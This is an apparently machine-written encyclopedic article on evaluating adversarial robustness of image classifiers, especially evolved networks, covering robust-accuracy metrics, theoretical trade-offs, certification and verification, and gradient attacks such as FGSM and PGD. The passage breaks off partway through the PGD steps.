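# Adversarial robustness as an evaluation criterion beyond accuracy on clean data

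## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and how networks are evolved

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs on purpose. Most developers judge a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, by the share of unaltered examples it sorts correctly. But an image classifier that scores well on ordinary photographs may fail on nearly all of them after changes too slight for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, within stated limits, so that the model gets it wrong. The weakness is older than modern neural networks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early cases to 1988 and to the spam filters of 2004, and credits two research groups with finding, in 2013, an effective way to produce adversarial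 examples for neural networks.

Neuroevolution designs or trains neural networks by repeated variation and selection. In this process, accuracy on held-out data describes the finished network and also determines which candidate networks survive to produce the next ones.

### Training, validation and test data

Developers commonly divide their labelled examples into three sets. They fit the model's parameters to the training set. They use the validation set to compare alternatives and tune decisions, such as how many layers a network should have or when training should stop. They use the test set only at the end, to estimate how the finished model will do on new inputs. Separate sets are needed because a model can memorise its training examples, and because when a developer picks the best of many candidates on one validation set, the winner's score is partly due to luck. Much of the work on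 robustness uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Its makers set aside 10,000 for testing, and developers take their validation images from the other 50,000.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified held-out inputs that a model classifies correctly. Using it to estimate future performance assumes that the training examples, the test examples and the inputs in later use are all drawn independently from the same distribution (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) explain in *Machine Learning Robustness* that standard training also relies on this assumption, because it minimises the average loss over the available samples as a stand-in for the expected loss over the whole distribution.

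Where the assumption holds, clean accuracy is quite precise. For a classifier that gets 94% of 10,000 test images right, the standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 10,000), or about a quarter of a percentage point. A larger test set would shrink that error but would not measure accuracy on inputs from elsewhere. Ben Braiek and Khomh argue that the assumption fails in most cases, because a training set is finite and the situations in which people use a model are practically endless. The usual result is good performance in development and poor performance in deployment, which engineers call train-serving skew.

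### Average inputs and chosen inputs

Average accuracy on typical inputs is a poor predictor of accuracy on inputs that someone has deliberately chosen. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing even one failure, so random testing barely distinguishes this system from one that never fails. An attacker can instead search for the failing input, and clean accuracy does not indicate how difficult that search will be.

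In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*, Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2022) attacked a hand-designed network with 36 million parameters and a clean accuracy of 94.78% on the CIFAR-10 test images. The attack algorithm could change each colour value by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range, in 50 small steps. Accuracy fell to 0.00%. The network had no defences, so the result applies to ordinary training rather than to the best achievable robustness.

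Such tests can be useful even where no attacker is likely. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary cannot make a system fail on purpose, that is strong evidence that it will not fail by chance either. This inference covers only the kinds of changes the adversary was allowed to make. The same guide also gives the main counterargument, that a developer may reasonably refuse to give up any clean accuracy for robustness where an attack is improbable and a mistake on an attacked input would do little harm. Carlini and colleagues add that the often-repeated example of altered road signs may matter little in practice, since few people have a financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

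The weight robustness deserves therefore depends on the application, but it is worth measuring in any case. NIST observes that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to be less robust, that those optimised for robustness may lose accuracy, and that evaluators should measure such qualities together. In their survey of AI governance, *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) likewise advise always reporting clean and adversarial performance side by side. Practice may lag behind this advice. The blog post *Breaking Things* describes a course on evaluation in which many participants had never run an adversarial test, though this is one teacher's impression of a single class.

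### Adversarial and natural robustness

Inputs can also change without anyone intending it. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Ben Braiek and Khomh mention traffic signs under heavy snow, when the training photographs come from a region with hardly any snow, and hospital data that change with the patients or the imaging equipment. They call resistance to such changes non-adversarial robustness, also commonly called "natural robustness". Adversarial robustness is resistance to deliberate changes, such as noise added to a medical image to make a classifier label a harmless mole as malignant.

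Evidence that a model is robust to small adversarial changes does not establish that it is robust to natural ones such as snow, or vice versa. Snow changes many pixels by far more than 3%, so a model that withstands every alteration of up to 3% may still misread a snow-covered sign. Coping with typical snow also does not show that a model can withstand the most damaging pattern an opponent could compute.

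Ben Braiek and Khomh define a model as robust if input variations from a specified domain of changes do not push its performance below a permitted tolerance level. A claim of robustness must state both the domain and the tolerance before anyone can check it. The tolerance depends on the use, so a tool that supports clinical decisions has less room for degradation than a spam filter. Ben Braiek and Khomh also treat good performance under i.i.d. conditions as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, so robustness adds to clean accuracy rather than replacing it.

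### Threat models, budgets and norms

For deliberate changes, the specification is a threat model, which states the assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues regard it as part of the defence. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the picture with another.

An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). In some settings, one kind of error matters much more than another. The maker of a malware detector, for example, worries mainly about malicious programs that pass as harmless, not harmless programs flagged as malicious.

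A white-box attack has full access to the model, while a black-box attack sees only its outputs or works on a substitute model. Full access is a strong assumption, made mainly to test a system against the worst case, as NIST explains. Carlini and colleagues add the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its workings secret. A model that resists white-box attacks also resists black-box ones, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

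The remaining part of a threat model is a limit on what the attacker may do to an input. For images the limit is usually a perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change that an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Let δ₁, …, δₙ be the changes to the n numbers that make up an image. Three norms are common:

- L0 counts the numbers that change at all.
- L2 is √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary straight-line distance.
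- L∞ is the largest single |δᵢ|, so that every number may change, but none by more than ε.

The choice of norm alters what a budget permits, as a calculation for CIFAR-10 makes plain. An image of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels consists of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The customary budgets are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. An attacker who uses the whole L∞ budget on every number produces an L2 change of

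√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74,

which is about 3.5 times the L2 budget. Every image leaves room for this, because a number between 0 and 1 can always move by 8/255 in at least one direction. Under the L2 budget, an attacker could make changes of that size to only 254 of the 3,072 numbers. He could, however, spend the entire 0.5 on one number and shift it by half its range, which the L∞ budget forbids. Neither set of permitted images contains the other, and a robustness figure for one norm does not convert into a figure for the other.

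The effect of a budget also depends on the scale of the input values. Many networks rescale their inputs before the first layer, and for several of the networks that Valentim and colleagues tested in 2022, this step enlarged every change about fourfold. An L2 budget of 0.5 measured after rescaling therefore allowed only about a quarter as much change to the original image as the same budget measured before it. Under their strongest L2 attack, one network kept 40.05% accuracy when the budget was measured after rescaling, but 0.21% when it was measured on the original images.

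Carlini and colleagues concede that budgets of this type match real threats poorly, since real attackers can rotate a picture or stick something on an object. They defend using these budgets because they are precise enough to test, and because a model that isn't robust to small bounded changes will almost certainly not be robust under more realistic conditions. That argument supports using the tests to find weak models, but gives much less support for concluding that a model that passes is robust.

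### Robust accuracy and its two denominators

Let N be the number of test inputs, N_c the number that a model classifies correctly before an attack, and N_s the number that it still classifies correctly afterwards. Clean accuracy is N_c/N. Two different fractions go by names such as "robust accuracy" or "adversarial accuracy":

- robust accuracy, N_s/N, the share of all test inputs that the model still gets right under the stated attack;
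- conditional robust accuracy, N_s/N_c, the share of the initially correct inputs that it still gets right.

Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by conditional robust accuracy. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the permitted changes include leaving the input as it is.

In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) report a clean accuracy of 84.08% for their network after training on adversarial examples. They also test it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks in which an input counts as robust only if it survives all of them. Of 10,000 test images, the network classifies about 8,400 correctly before the attack and about 3,400 after it. Its robust accuracy is 33.96%, and its conditional robust accuracy, which counts only the images it classified correctly at first, is 40.40%. The paper's abstract gives an "overall accuracy" of up to 40%, but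 in the body that phrase is used only for the 33.96%. An older network in the same experiments reached a robust accuracy of about 40%, so a reader who relied on the abstract could conclude that the two networks tied, when the new one is about six percentage points lower.

Practice varies even within one research group. Valentim and colleagues divided by the complete test set in 2022, but the main table of the group's 2026 paper uses conditional robust accuracy. This measure separates the damage done by the attack from the mistakes the model made anyway, but it can mislead badly when reported alone. A model that labels every picture "cat" has a clean accuracy of 10% on ten equally large classes and a conditional robust accuracy of 100%, because no alteration changes its output.

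Computing the true worst case for a network is usually intractable, so evaluators run attacks and count the failures they find. A better attack may find more, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the real value, whereas clean accuracy is an ordinary estimate that may be too high or too low.

### The evolutionary loop

*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure of an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions and a fitness function F, which scores candidates to determine which survive. In each generation, it selects parents according to F, produces offspring by mutation or recombination, and selects the next population from the old candidates and the offspring, again according to F. It repeats these steps until it meets a stopping rule.

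Applied to the layout of a neural network, a generation runs as follows:

1. Encode: represent each network in a form that a program can alter, such as a list of layers with their sizes and connections.
2. Vary: add, copy or remove a layer, redirect a connection, change a setting.
3. Train: build each new network and fit its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, to the training data.
4. Score: compute the fitness on data that training did not use.
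5. Select: keep the best candidates as parents of the next generation.

In the *NERO-Net* experiments, Valentim and colleagues produced four offspring per generation for 100 generations, or 400 evaluations per run. They divided the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into 43,000 for training, 3,500 for deciding when to stop training and 3,500 for the fitness score, and kept the 10,000 test images out of the search. The separate test set is needed because, at a clean accuracy of 87%, a score from 3,500 images has a standard error of nearly 0.6 percentage points, so the top score among 400 candidates will often be partly due to chance.

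Evolution can also set the weights themselves. The encoding is then the list of weights, mutation changes their values, and there is no separate training step. This is possible because an evolutionary algorithm needs only a score for each candidate. It doesn't need the gradient, which ordinary training uses to work out how changing each weight would change the error. Some methods evolve layout and weights together. If evolution sets the weights and no other training follows, a developer can influence the finished network's robustness only through selection, whereas if evolution chooses only the layout, the developer can also influence it through the training of the weights.

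### Why an unmeasured property gets no direct selection pressure

Both selection steps use only a candidate's fitness. Suppose network A has a clean accuracy of 94.0% and a robust accuracy of 20%, while network B has a clean accuracy of 94.2% and a robust accuracy of 0%. If fitness is clean accuracy, B ranks above A, and the algorithm discards A whenever there is room for only one of them. The algorithm also treats two networks with equal clean accuracy as interchangeable, however much their robust accuracies differ.

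This does not prove that evolving networks for accuracy must make them fragile. Robustness could rise if the layouts that favour accuracy also favour robustness, or fall if the two conflict. But if the fitness function does not include robustness, the search does not correct a decline. From their 2022 measurements, Valentim and colleagues concluded that the evolutionary methods they examined do not seem to find networks robust to L∞ changes, at least when robustness is not an explicit objective.

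To select for robustness as well as accuracy, *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks* (2019) defines fitness as the sum of the two, where robustness is the accuracy on adversarial samples. By this measure, A scores 1.14 and B 0.942, which reverses their ranking. Dong and colleagues describe an alternative that keeps the scores separate and selects for good trade-offs between them, so that the search ends with a range of networks instead of one.

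## What mathematics says about clean accuracy and robustness

Selecting networks for clean accuracy alone does not guarantee robustness, because for some data distributions every highly accurate classifier is fragile. For other distributions, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but developers may have no practical way to find it. Other theorems relate a model's errors in random noise to the distance to its nearest adversarial example, or bound its error on shifted data. It is sometimes possible to prove, for a given model and input, that no small change to the input alters the model's answer.

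### How small changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. For an input x₁, …, xₙ with weights w₁, …, wₙ and constant b, the score is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. An attacker who may change every number by up to ε does the most damage by moving each one the full distance, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This moves the score by

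ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the budget ε stays the same however many numbers an input has, while the change in the score grows with n. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 numbers, an average weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, each single change moves the score by only 0.0003, but together they move it by 0.96.

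Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each number moves up or down by ε at random, the expected change in the score is zero. If the weights are equal in size, the standard deviation of that change is εm√n, or 0.017 in this example, so the attacker's change is about 55 times as large. A model can therefore tolerate random noise well and still fail when an attacker chooses a pattern of the same strength.

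An attack succeeds only if it moves the score past zero. The unaltered score may also grow with n if many inputs carry evidence for the right class, so a large number of inputs does not by itself make a linear model fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues tested logistic regression, a linear classifier, on handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of digits. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered images, and 99% after each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That limit is large, but people can still read the altered digits easily. For a linear model, the formula gives the exact worst case, so no better attack exists within the same limit.

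Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that neural networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly because designers favour nearly linear components, which are easy to train. This idea led to the fast gradient sign method, which computes how the training error depends on each input number and shifts each number by ε in the direction that increases the error. With ε again set to 0.25, the method caused a neural network to misclassify 89.4% of altered digits.

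The method works, but later measurements contradict part of the explanation. Many networks compute functions made up of linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports an experiment in which an image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. This refutes the assumption that the network is exactly linear around an input. However, a function can still rise steadily across many pieces if its slope changes only slightly from one to the next, so the claim that small changes accumulate may still hold.

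Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that deep networks, unlike linear models, can represent functions that stay constant around each training example. Ordinary training does not require this. Adding random noise of size ε to the training images hardly helped. A network trained this way still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on adversarial examples. Both figures are for the single-step attack, and stronger attacks might cause more errors.

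### A distribution that forces a trade-off

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which high clean accuracy rules out high robust accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
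- Each weak feature equals ηy plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is a small number.

Suppose that p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a clean accuracy of 95%. No attack with a budget below 1 can change its prediction, because the strong feature is always +1 or −1. A classifier that uses the sign of the weak features' average has a clean accuracy of 99.87%, because the average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. But an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature against the label, which moves the mean of the average to −0.03y and reduces the second classifier's accuracy to 0.13%.

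Tsipras and colleagues proved that this conflict affects every classifier on this distribution. For p of at least 0.5 and below 1, and a budget of at least 2η,

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × clean error rate.

The proof uses the fact that, after the shift, an example with a correct strong feature has the same distribution as an unaltered example of the opposite class with a wrong strong feature. A classifier that is right about one is therefore wrong about the other. Let A be the classifier's error rate on unaltered examples with a correct strong feature, and B its error rate on those with a wrong one. The clean error rate is pA + (1 − p)B, and accuracy after the attack is pB + (1 − p)A. Since p is at least 1 − p, this accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error rate.

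With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. It is wrong on 1% of unaltered examples, and examples with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data, so it is wrong on at most a fifth of them. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the attacked examples that have a correct strong feature. These make up 95% of the data, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19.

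The limit on robust accuracy rises to 76% at a clean accuracy of 96%, and to 95% at a clean accuracy of 95%, which the classifier that uses only the strong feature attains. Below a clean accuracy of about 94.7%, the limit exceeds 100% and has no effect. The trade-off concerns the last few points of clean accuracy, which a classifier can gain only by relying on the weak features. More training data would not remove it, since the result holds even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

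If networks were evolved on such data, a fitness function based on clean accuracy would select against robustness. It would score the classifier with 99.87% clean and 0.13% robust accuracy higher than the one with 95% of each. Tsipras and colleagues proved a similar result for ordinary training of support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier. For suitable values of η and p, minimising the usual loss gives a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%, while minimising the worst-case loss makes both accuracies equal to p.

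Higher clean accuracy can be harmful even without an attacker. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) considers a given disturbance instead of a worst-case one. If the model's robustness to that disturbance is below one half, higher clean accuracy lowers accuracy on disturbed inputs. For example, suppose a disturbance reverses 60% of the answers in a two-class problem, right and wrong alike. A model with 80% clean accuracy then scores 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44%, and one with 90% scores 42%.

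Real images may not resemble the theorem's constructed distribution. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, Tsipras and colleagues measured 92.20% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy after ordinary training. Adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples generated as the model learns, gave 79.57% clean accuracy and 41.93% robust accuracy. This tradeoff fits the theorem, but it would also appear if current training methods were poor at achieving both. In the same experiments, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST, so robustness does not always reduce clean accuracy in practice.

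### Separation between real image classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. The paper calls a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. On such a distribution, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class has 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy for every budget below r. An unaltered input is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a change smaller than r, it is less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier still assigns it correctly.

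To check whether real data meet the condition, Yang and colleagues measured the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. Half the smallest of these distances is the largest r that the data allow. The final column of the table divides this r by the budget that researchers usually test.

| Data set | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance, as a multiple of ε |
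|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

The SVHN figure excludes three of 73,257 training images because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet also contained a few duplicates and noisy images. Test images were slightly farther still from training images of other classes. Yang and colleagues add that the distribution in the trade-off theorem is not r-separated, because Gaussian noise is unbounded and makes the two classes overlap.

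But distances within a finite sample are weak evidence about the whole distribution. The constructed data of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, every pair of examples from opposite classes in a sample of 50,000 would almost certainly differ by more than 3.5 on at least one feature. Half of 3.5 is about 29 times the budget of 0.06, yet the theorem limits a classifier with 99% clean accuracy to at most 19% robust accuracy. The conclusion of Yang and colleagues also depends on their stated assumption that the sampled images represent the full range of each class.

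People recognise photographs after changes of 8/255, which also suggests that good robust classification of images is possible. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. On this evidence, a model can probably be both highly accurate and highly robust on ordinary photographs, but it may have to give up the last few points of benchmark accuracy.

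Knowing that a robust classifier exists is also not enough to train one. The nearest-class rule requires knowing every image that could belong to each class. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues obtained 93.81% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy with ordinary training. TRADES, a method that penalises a network for changing its output when its input changes slightly, gave 84.46% clean accuracy and 48.58% robust accuracy under a ten-step attack. The same network reached about 99% clean and 91% robust accuracy on its training images, so its robustness carried over to new images less well than its clean accuracy did.

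Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to improve performance on new data. On SVHN, it raised TRADES's clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy barely changed, and robust accuracy rose to 52.32%. These gains support the view that training methods account for part of the observed trade-off. Yang and colleagues also cite theoretical examples in which a robust classifier needs more training data or far more computation than an accurate one. They suggest architecture search as one way to improve both accuracy and robustness, since designers have so far tailored architectures to accuracy.

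### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Random testing measures how common errors are around an input, while an attacker needs to know how close the nearest one is. For a linear boundary, each quantity determines the other. Take a correctly classified input at an L2 distance D from the boundary, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of its numbers. Only the part of the noise at right angles to the boundary can push the input across. That part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ, regardless of how many numbers the input has. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The error rate in noise is then μ = Φ(−D/σ), and solving for the distance gives

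D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) considers a model with a 1% error rate under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original input. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, where n is the number of input values. With three values that is 0.17, shorter than the distance to the nearest error, but with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image it is 5.54, or 24 times that distance. A model can therefore classify 99% of very noisy copies of an image correctly and still have an adversarial example very close to the original.

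The formula does not hold for every boundary. A classifier that erred only on inputs more than 5.71 away from the original image would also misclassify about 1% of noisy copies, but its nearest error would be 5.71 away instead of 0.23. Ford and colleagues therefore checked real networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each network, they found the noise level at which it misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used a gradient-based attack to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the linear prediction. An adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

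The formula can also be inaccurate for individual images. With noise of σ = 0.08 added, one network mistook a photograph of a panda for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, but an attack aimed at the poodle class found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for the poodle error.

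A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for a boundary of any shape. If a model misclassifies a share μ of noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem limits how far the noisy copies can be from an error, not how far the original image can be, so the imagined classifier is consistent with it. By the same theorem, half of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1 can be at least 0.5 from any error only if the error rate in that noise is no higher than Φ(−5), or about three in ten million. A tester would need millions of random trials per image to confirm such a rate.

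### A bound on error after a distribution shift

Added noise is one particular change in the data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound that covers any distribution shift in a two-class problem. They call the distribution of the training data the source, and the distribution in later use the target. Let H be the set of classifiers under consideration, such as all possible weight settings of one network layout. For every classifier in H,

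target error ≤ source error + ½D + λ.

D measures the difference between the source and target distributions using pairs of classifiers in H. Each pair disagrees on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and D is twice the largest gap between those two fractions. The term λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in H can achieve.

To prove the bound, let h be the classifier in use and h* the one with the smallest combined error. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target inputs. By the definition of D, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on source inputs by at most ½D. The source rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h*'s source and target errors.

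Clean accuracy estimates only the source error, not D or λ. If ½D is 10% and λ is 3%, a classifier with a source error of 2% could have a target error of up to 15%. A developer can estimate D from unlabelled inputs by training classifiers to tell source data from target data, but estimating λ requires labelled target data.

Ben-David and colleagues' spam filter example shows why both terms matter. If a new user's messages are very different from those in the training data, D may be large. If the messages are similar but she wants newsletters that everyone else marks as spam, D may be close to zero while λ is large, and comparing the inputs alone would not reveal this problem.

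For modern networks, the bound is more useful as a list of what to check than as a number. If H contains a classifier that perfectly distinguishes snowy photographs from clear ones, and another that always gives the same answer, then ½D is 1 and the bound permits any error rate. Estimating D from samples adds a further term, which depends on the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of one million and 50,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, that term alone is about 86, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a large D doesn't show that a model will fail, and developers can find out only by testing it on shifted data.

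### Certificates from randomised smoothing

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within the budget alters a model's answer on a given input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain one by building a new classifier from an existing network. Given an input, the new classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies, runs the network on each, and returns the most frequent class. Suppose that the network gives the top class with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B. The smoothed classifier then returns the same class for every change with an L2 length below

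R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 0.58. It falls to 0.32 when p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.10.

When p_B = 1 − p_A, the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the distance to a linear boundary with an error rate of 1 − p_A in noise. Cohen and colleagues proved that, among all networks with the same p_A, the worst case is a linear boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. An attacker who moves the input a distance s can therefore lower the top class's probability no further than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ), which stays above one half while s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). They also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without more information about the network.

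The guarantee requires no assumptions about how the network works, so it applies to hand-designed and evolved networks of any size. It covers only the smoothed classifier, and the original network may remain fragile. It also guarantees only that the answer will not change, and a wrong answer can be as stable as a right one. Testers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs classified correctly with a radius at least as large as the budget. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

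On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 for a smoothed classifier with a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 1.0 the figures were 37% and 57%, and at 3.0 they were 12% and 44%. A change of length 1.0 can shift 100 pixels by 25 of the 255 brightness levels. Smoothing with more noise allows larger radii but reduces clean accuracy.

A tester has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so each certificate is valid only with high confidence. The number of samples also limits the radius. If all of 100,000 noisy copies of an image receive the same class, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. That takes 100,000 runs of the network for one image. An evolutionary search with 400 candidates and 3,500 images per fitness score would need 140 billion runs. Using fewer samples would reduce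 that number but would also make the radii smaller.

Gaussian smoothing also suits the L2 norm much better than other norms. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that the method certifies only round L2 regions, and that researchers have developed other noise distributions for regions of other shapes. A 224 × 224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 color values, so an L2 radius of 0.5 covers all L∞ changes only up to 0.5/√150,528, or about a third of one brightness level. The 49% result therefore gives almost no assurance against an L∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255.

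### Exact and relaxed verification

Formal verification analyses the original network directly. An exact method either proves that no change within the budget alters the answer or finds one that does. Many networks are built from units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Once each unit is fixed in one of these two modes, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But if k units could be in either mode, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that computing a network's robust accuracy is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

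A relaxed method computes limits on the output and certifies the answer if even the worst value within those limits leaves it unchanged. The method may fail to certify a robust answer, although it never certifies a fragile one. For example, suppose that two units always equal each other and lie between 0 and 1, and that the output is their difference plus 0.5. The output is always 0.5, but a method that tracks each unit's range separately can conclude only that it lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so it cannot prove that the output is positive.

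Developers can also design networks that are easy to certify. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does. In a network with this property, an input change of length ε can alter each class's score by at most ε, so the answer cannot change if the top score leads by more than 2ε. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* uses such networks to quickly calculate a lower bound on robust accuracy. However, Yang and colleagues say that the best methods for training these networks produce functions of limited expressive power.

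In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported that exact methods worked only on networks with up to about 100,000 activations, the outputs of individual units. Even at that size, developers had to train the network in a way that reduced what it could learn. No relaxed method had worked on a network that could classify ImageNet images.

Researchers now run verification tools on larger networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that 11 teams entered 13 tools. The benchmarks included image networks for Tiny ImageNet, vision transformers and a VGG-16, which in its standard form has about 138 million weights. α,β-CROWN came first, Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. The winner combines relaxed and exact reasoning. It computes linear bounds for each unit and carries them through the network. Where these are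 too loose, it splits the problem into cases and computes tighter bounds for each.

A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and nothing if it runs out of time. The organisers then scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100, even if it solved only a small share of the problems, so the final ranking does not show how many problems the tools solved. The time limits for one benchmark can total at most six hours, which allows, for example, 100 problems of 3.6 minutes each. A typical problem concerns a single image, so at 3.6 minutes each, checking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could take 25 days on one machine.

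A proof's reliability also depends on the software that produced it. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer to a competition problem, but the correct answer is usually unknown in advance, so the organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Many tools also assume exact real arithmetic, while computers run networks with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for 2026, so that a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly and is checked by running the network in one fixed software version. A counterexample that meets the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns full points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. For inputs extremely close to a boundary, rounding can still affect whether a counterexample counts.

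## Testing a model with attacks

Robust accuracy measured by an attack is only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, so it depends on the quality of the attack as well as on the model. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers repeatedly re-tested defences with high published scores and found that better attacks lowered those scores sharply.

### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every number in an image by the full budget in a single step. Let L(x, y) be the loss for an image x with correct label y, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability, and let ∇ₓL be its gradient with respect to the image. The altered image is

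x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Finally, the evaluator clips any value that has left the valid range. The attack takes about as much computation as one training step on the same image. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with a large budget of 0.1 to produce an error rate of 87.15% on rescaled CIFAR-10 images. But *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the attack was designed to be fast rather than optimal. The gradient describes the loss only close to the original image. If the loss surface curves, the best direction at the start may be a poor one once every pixel has moved by ε.

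Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with curvature by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this version:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every number by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
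4. Project: if any number is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
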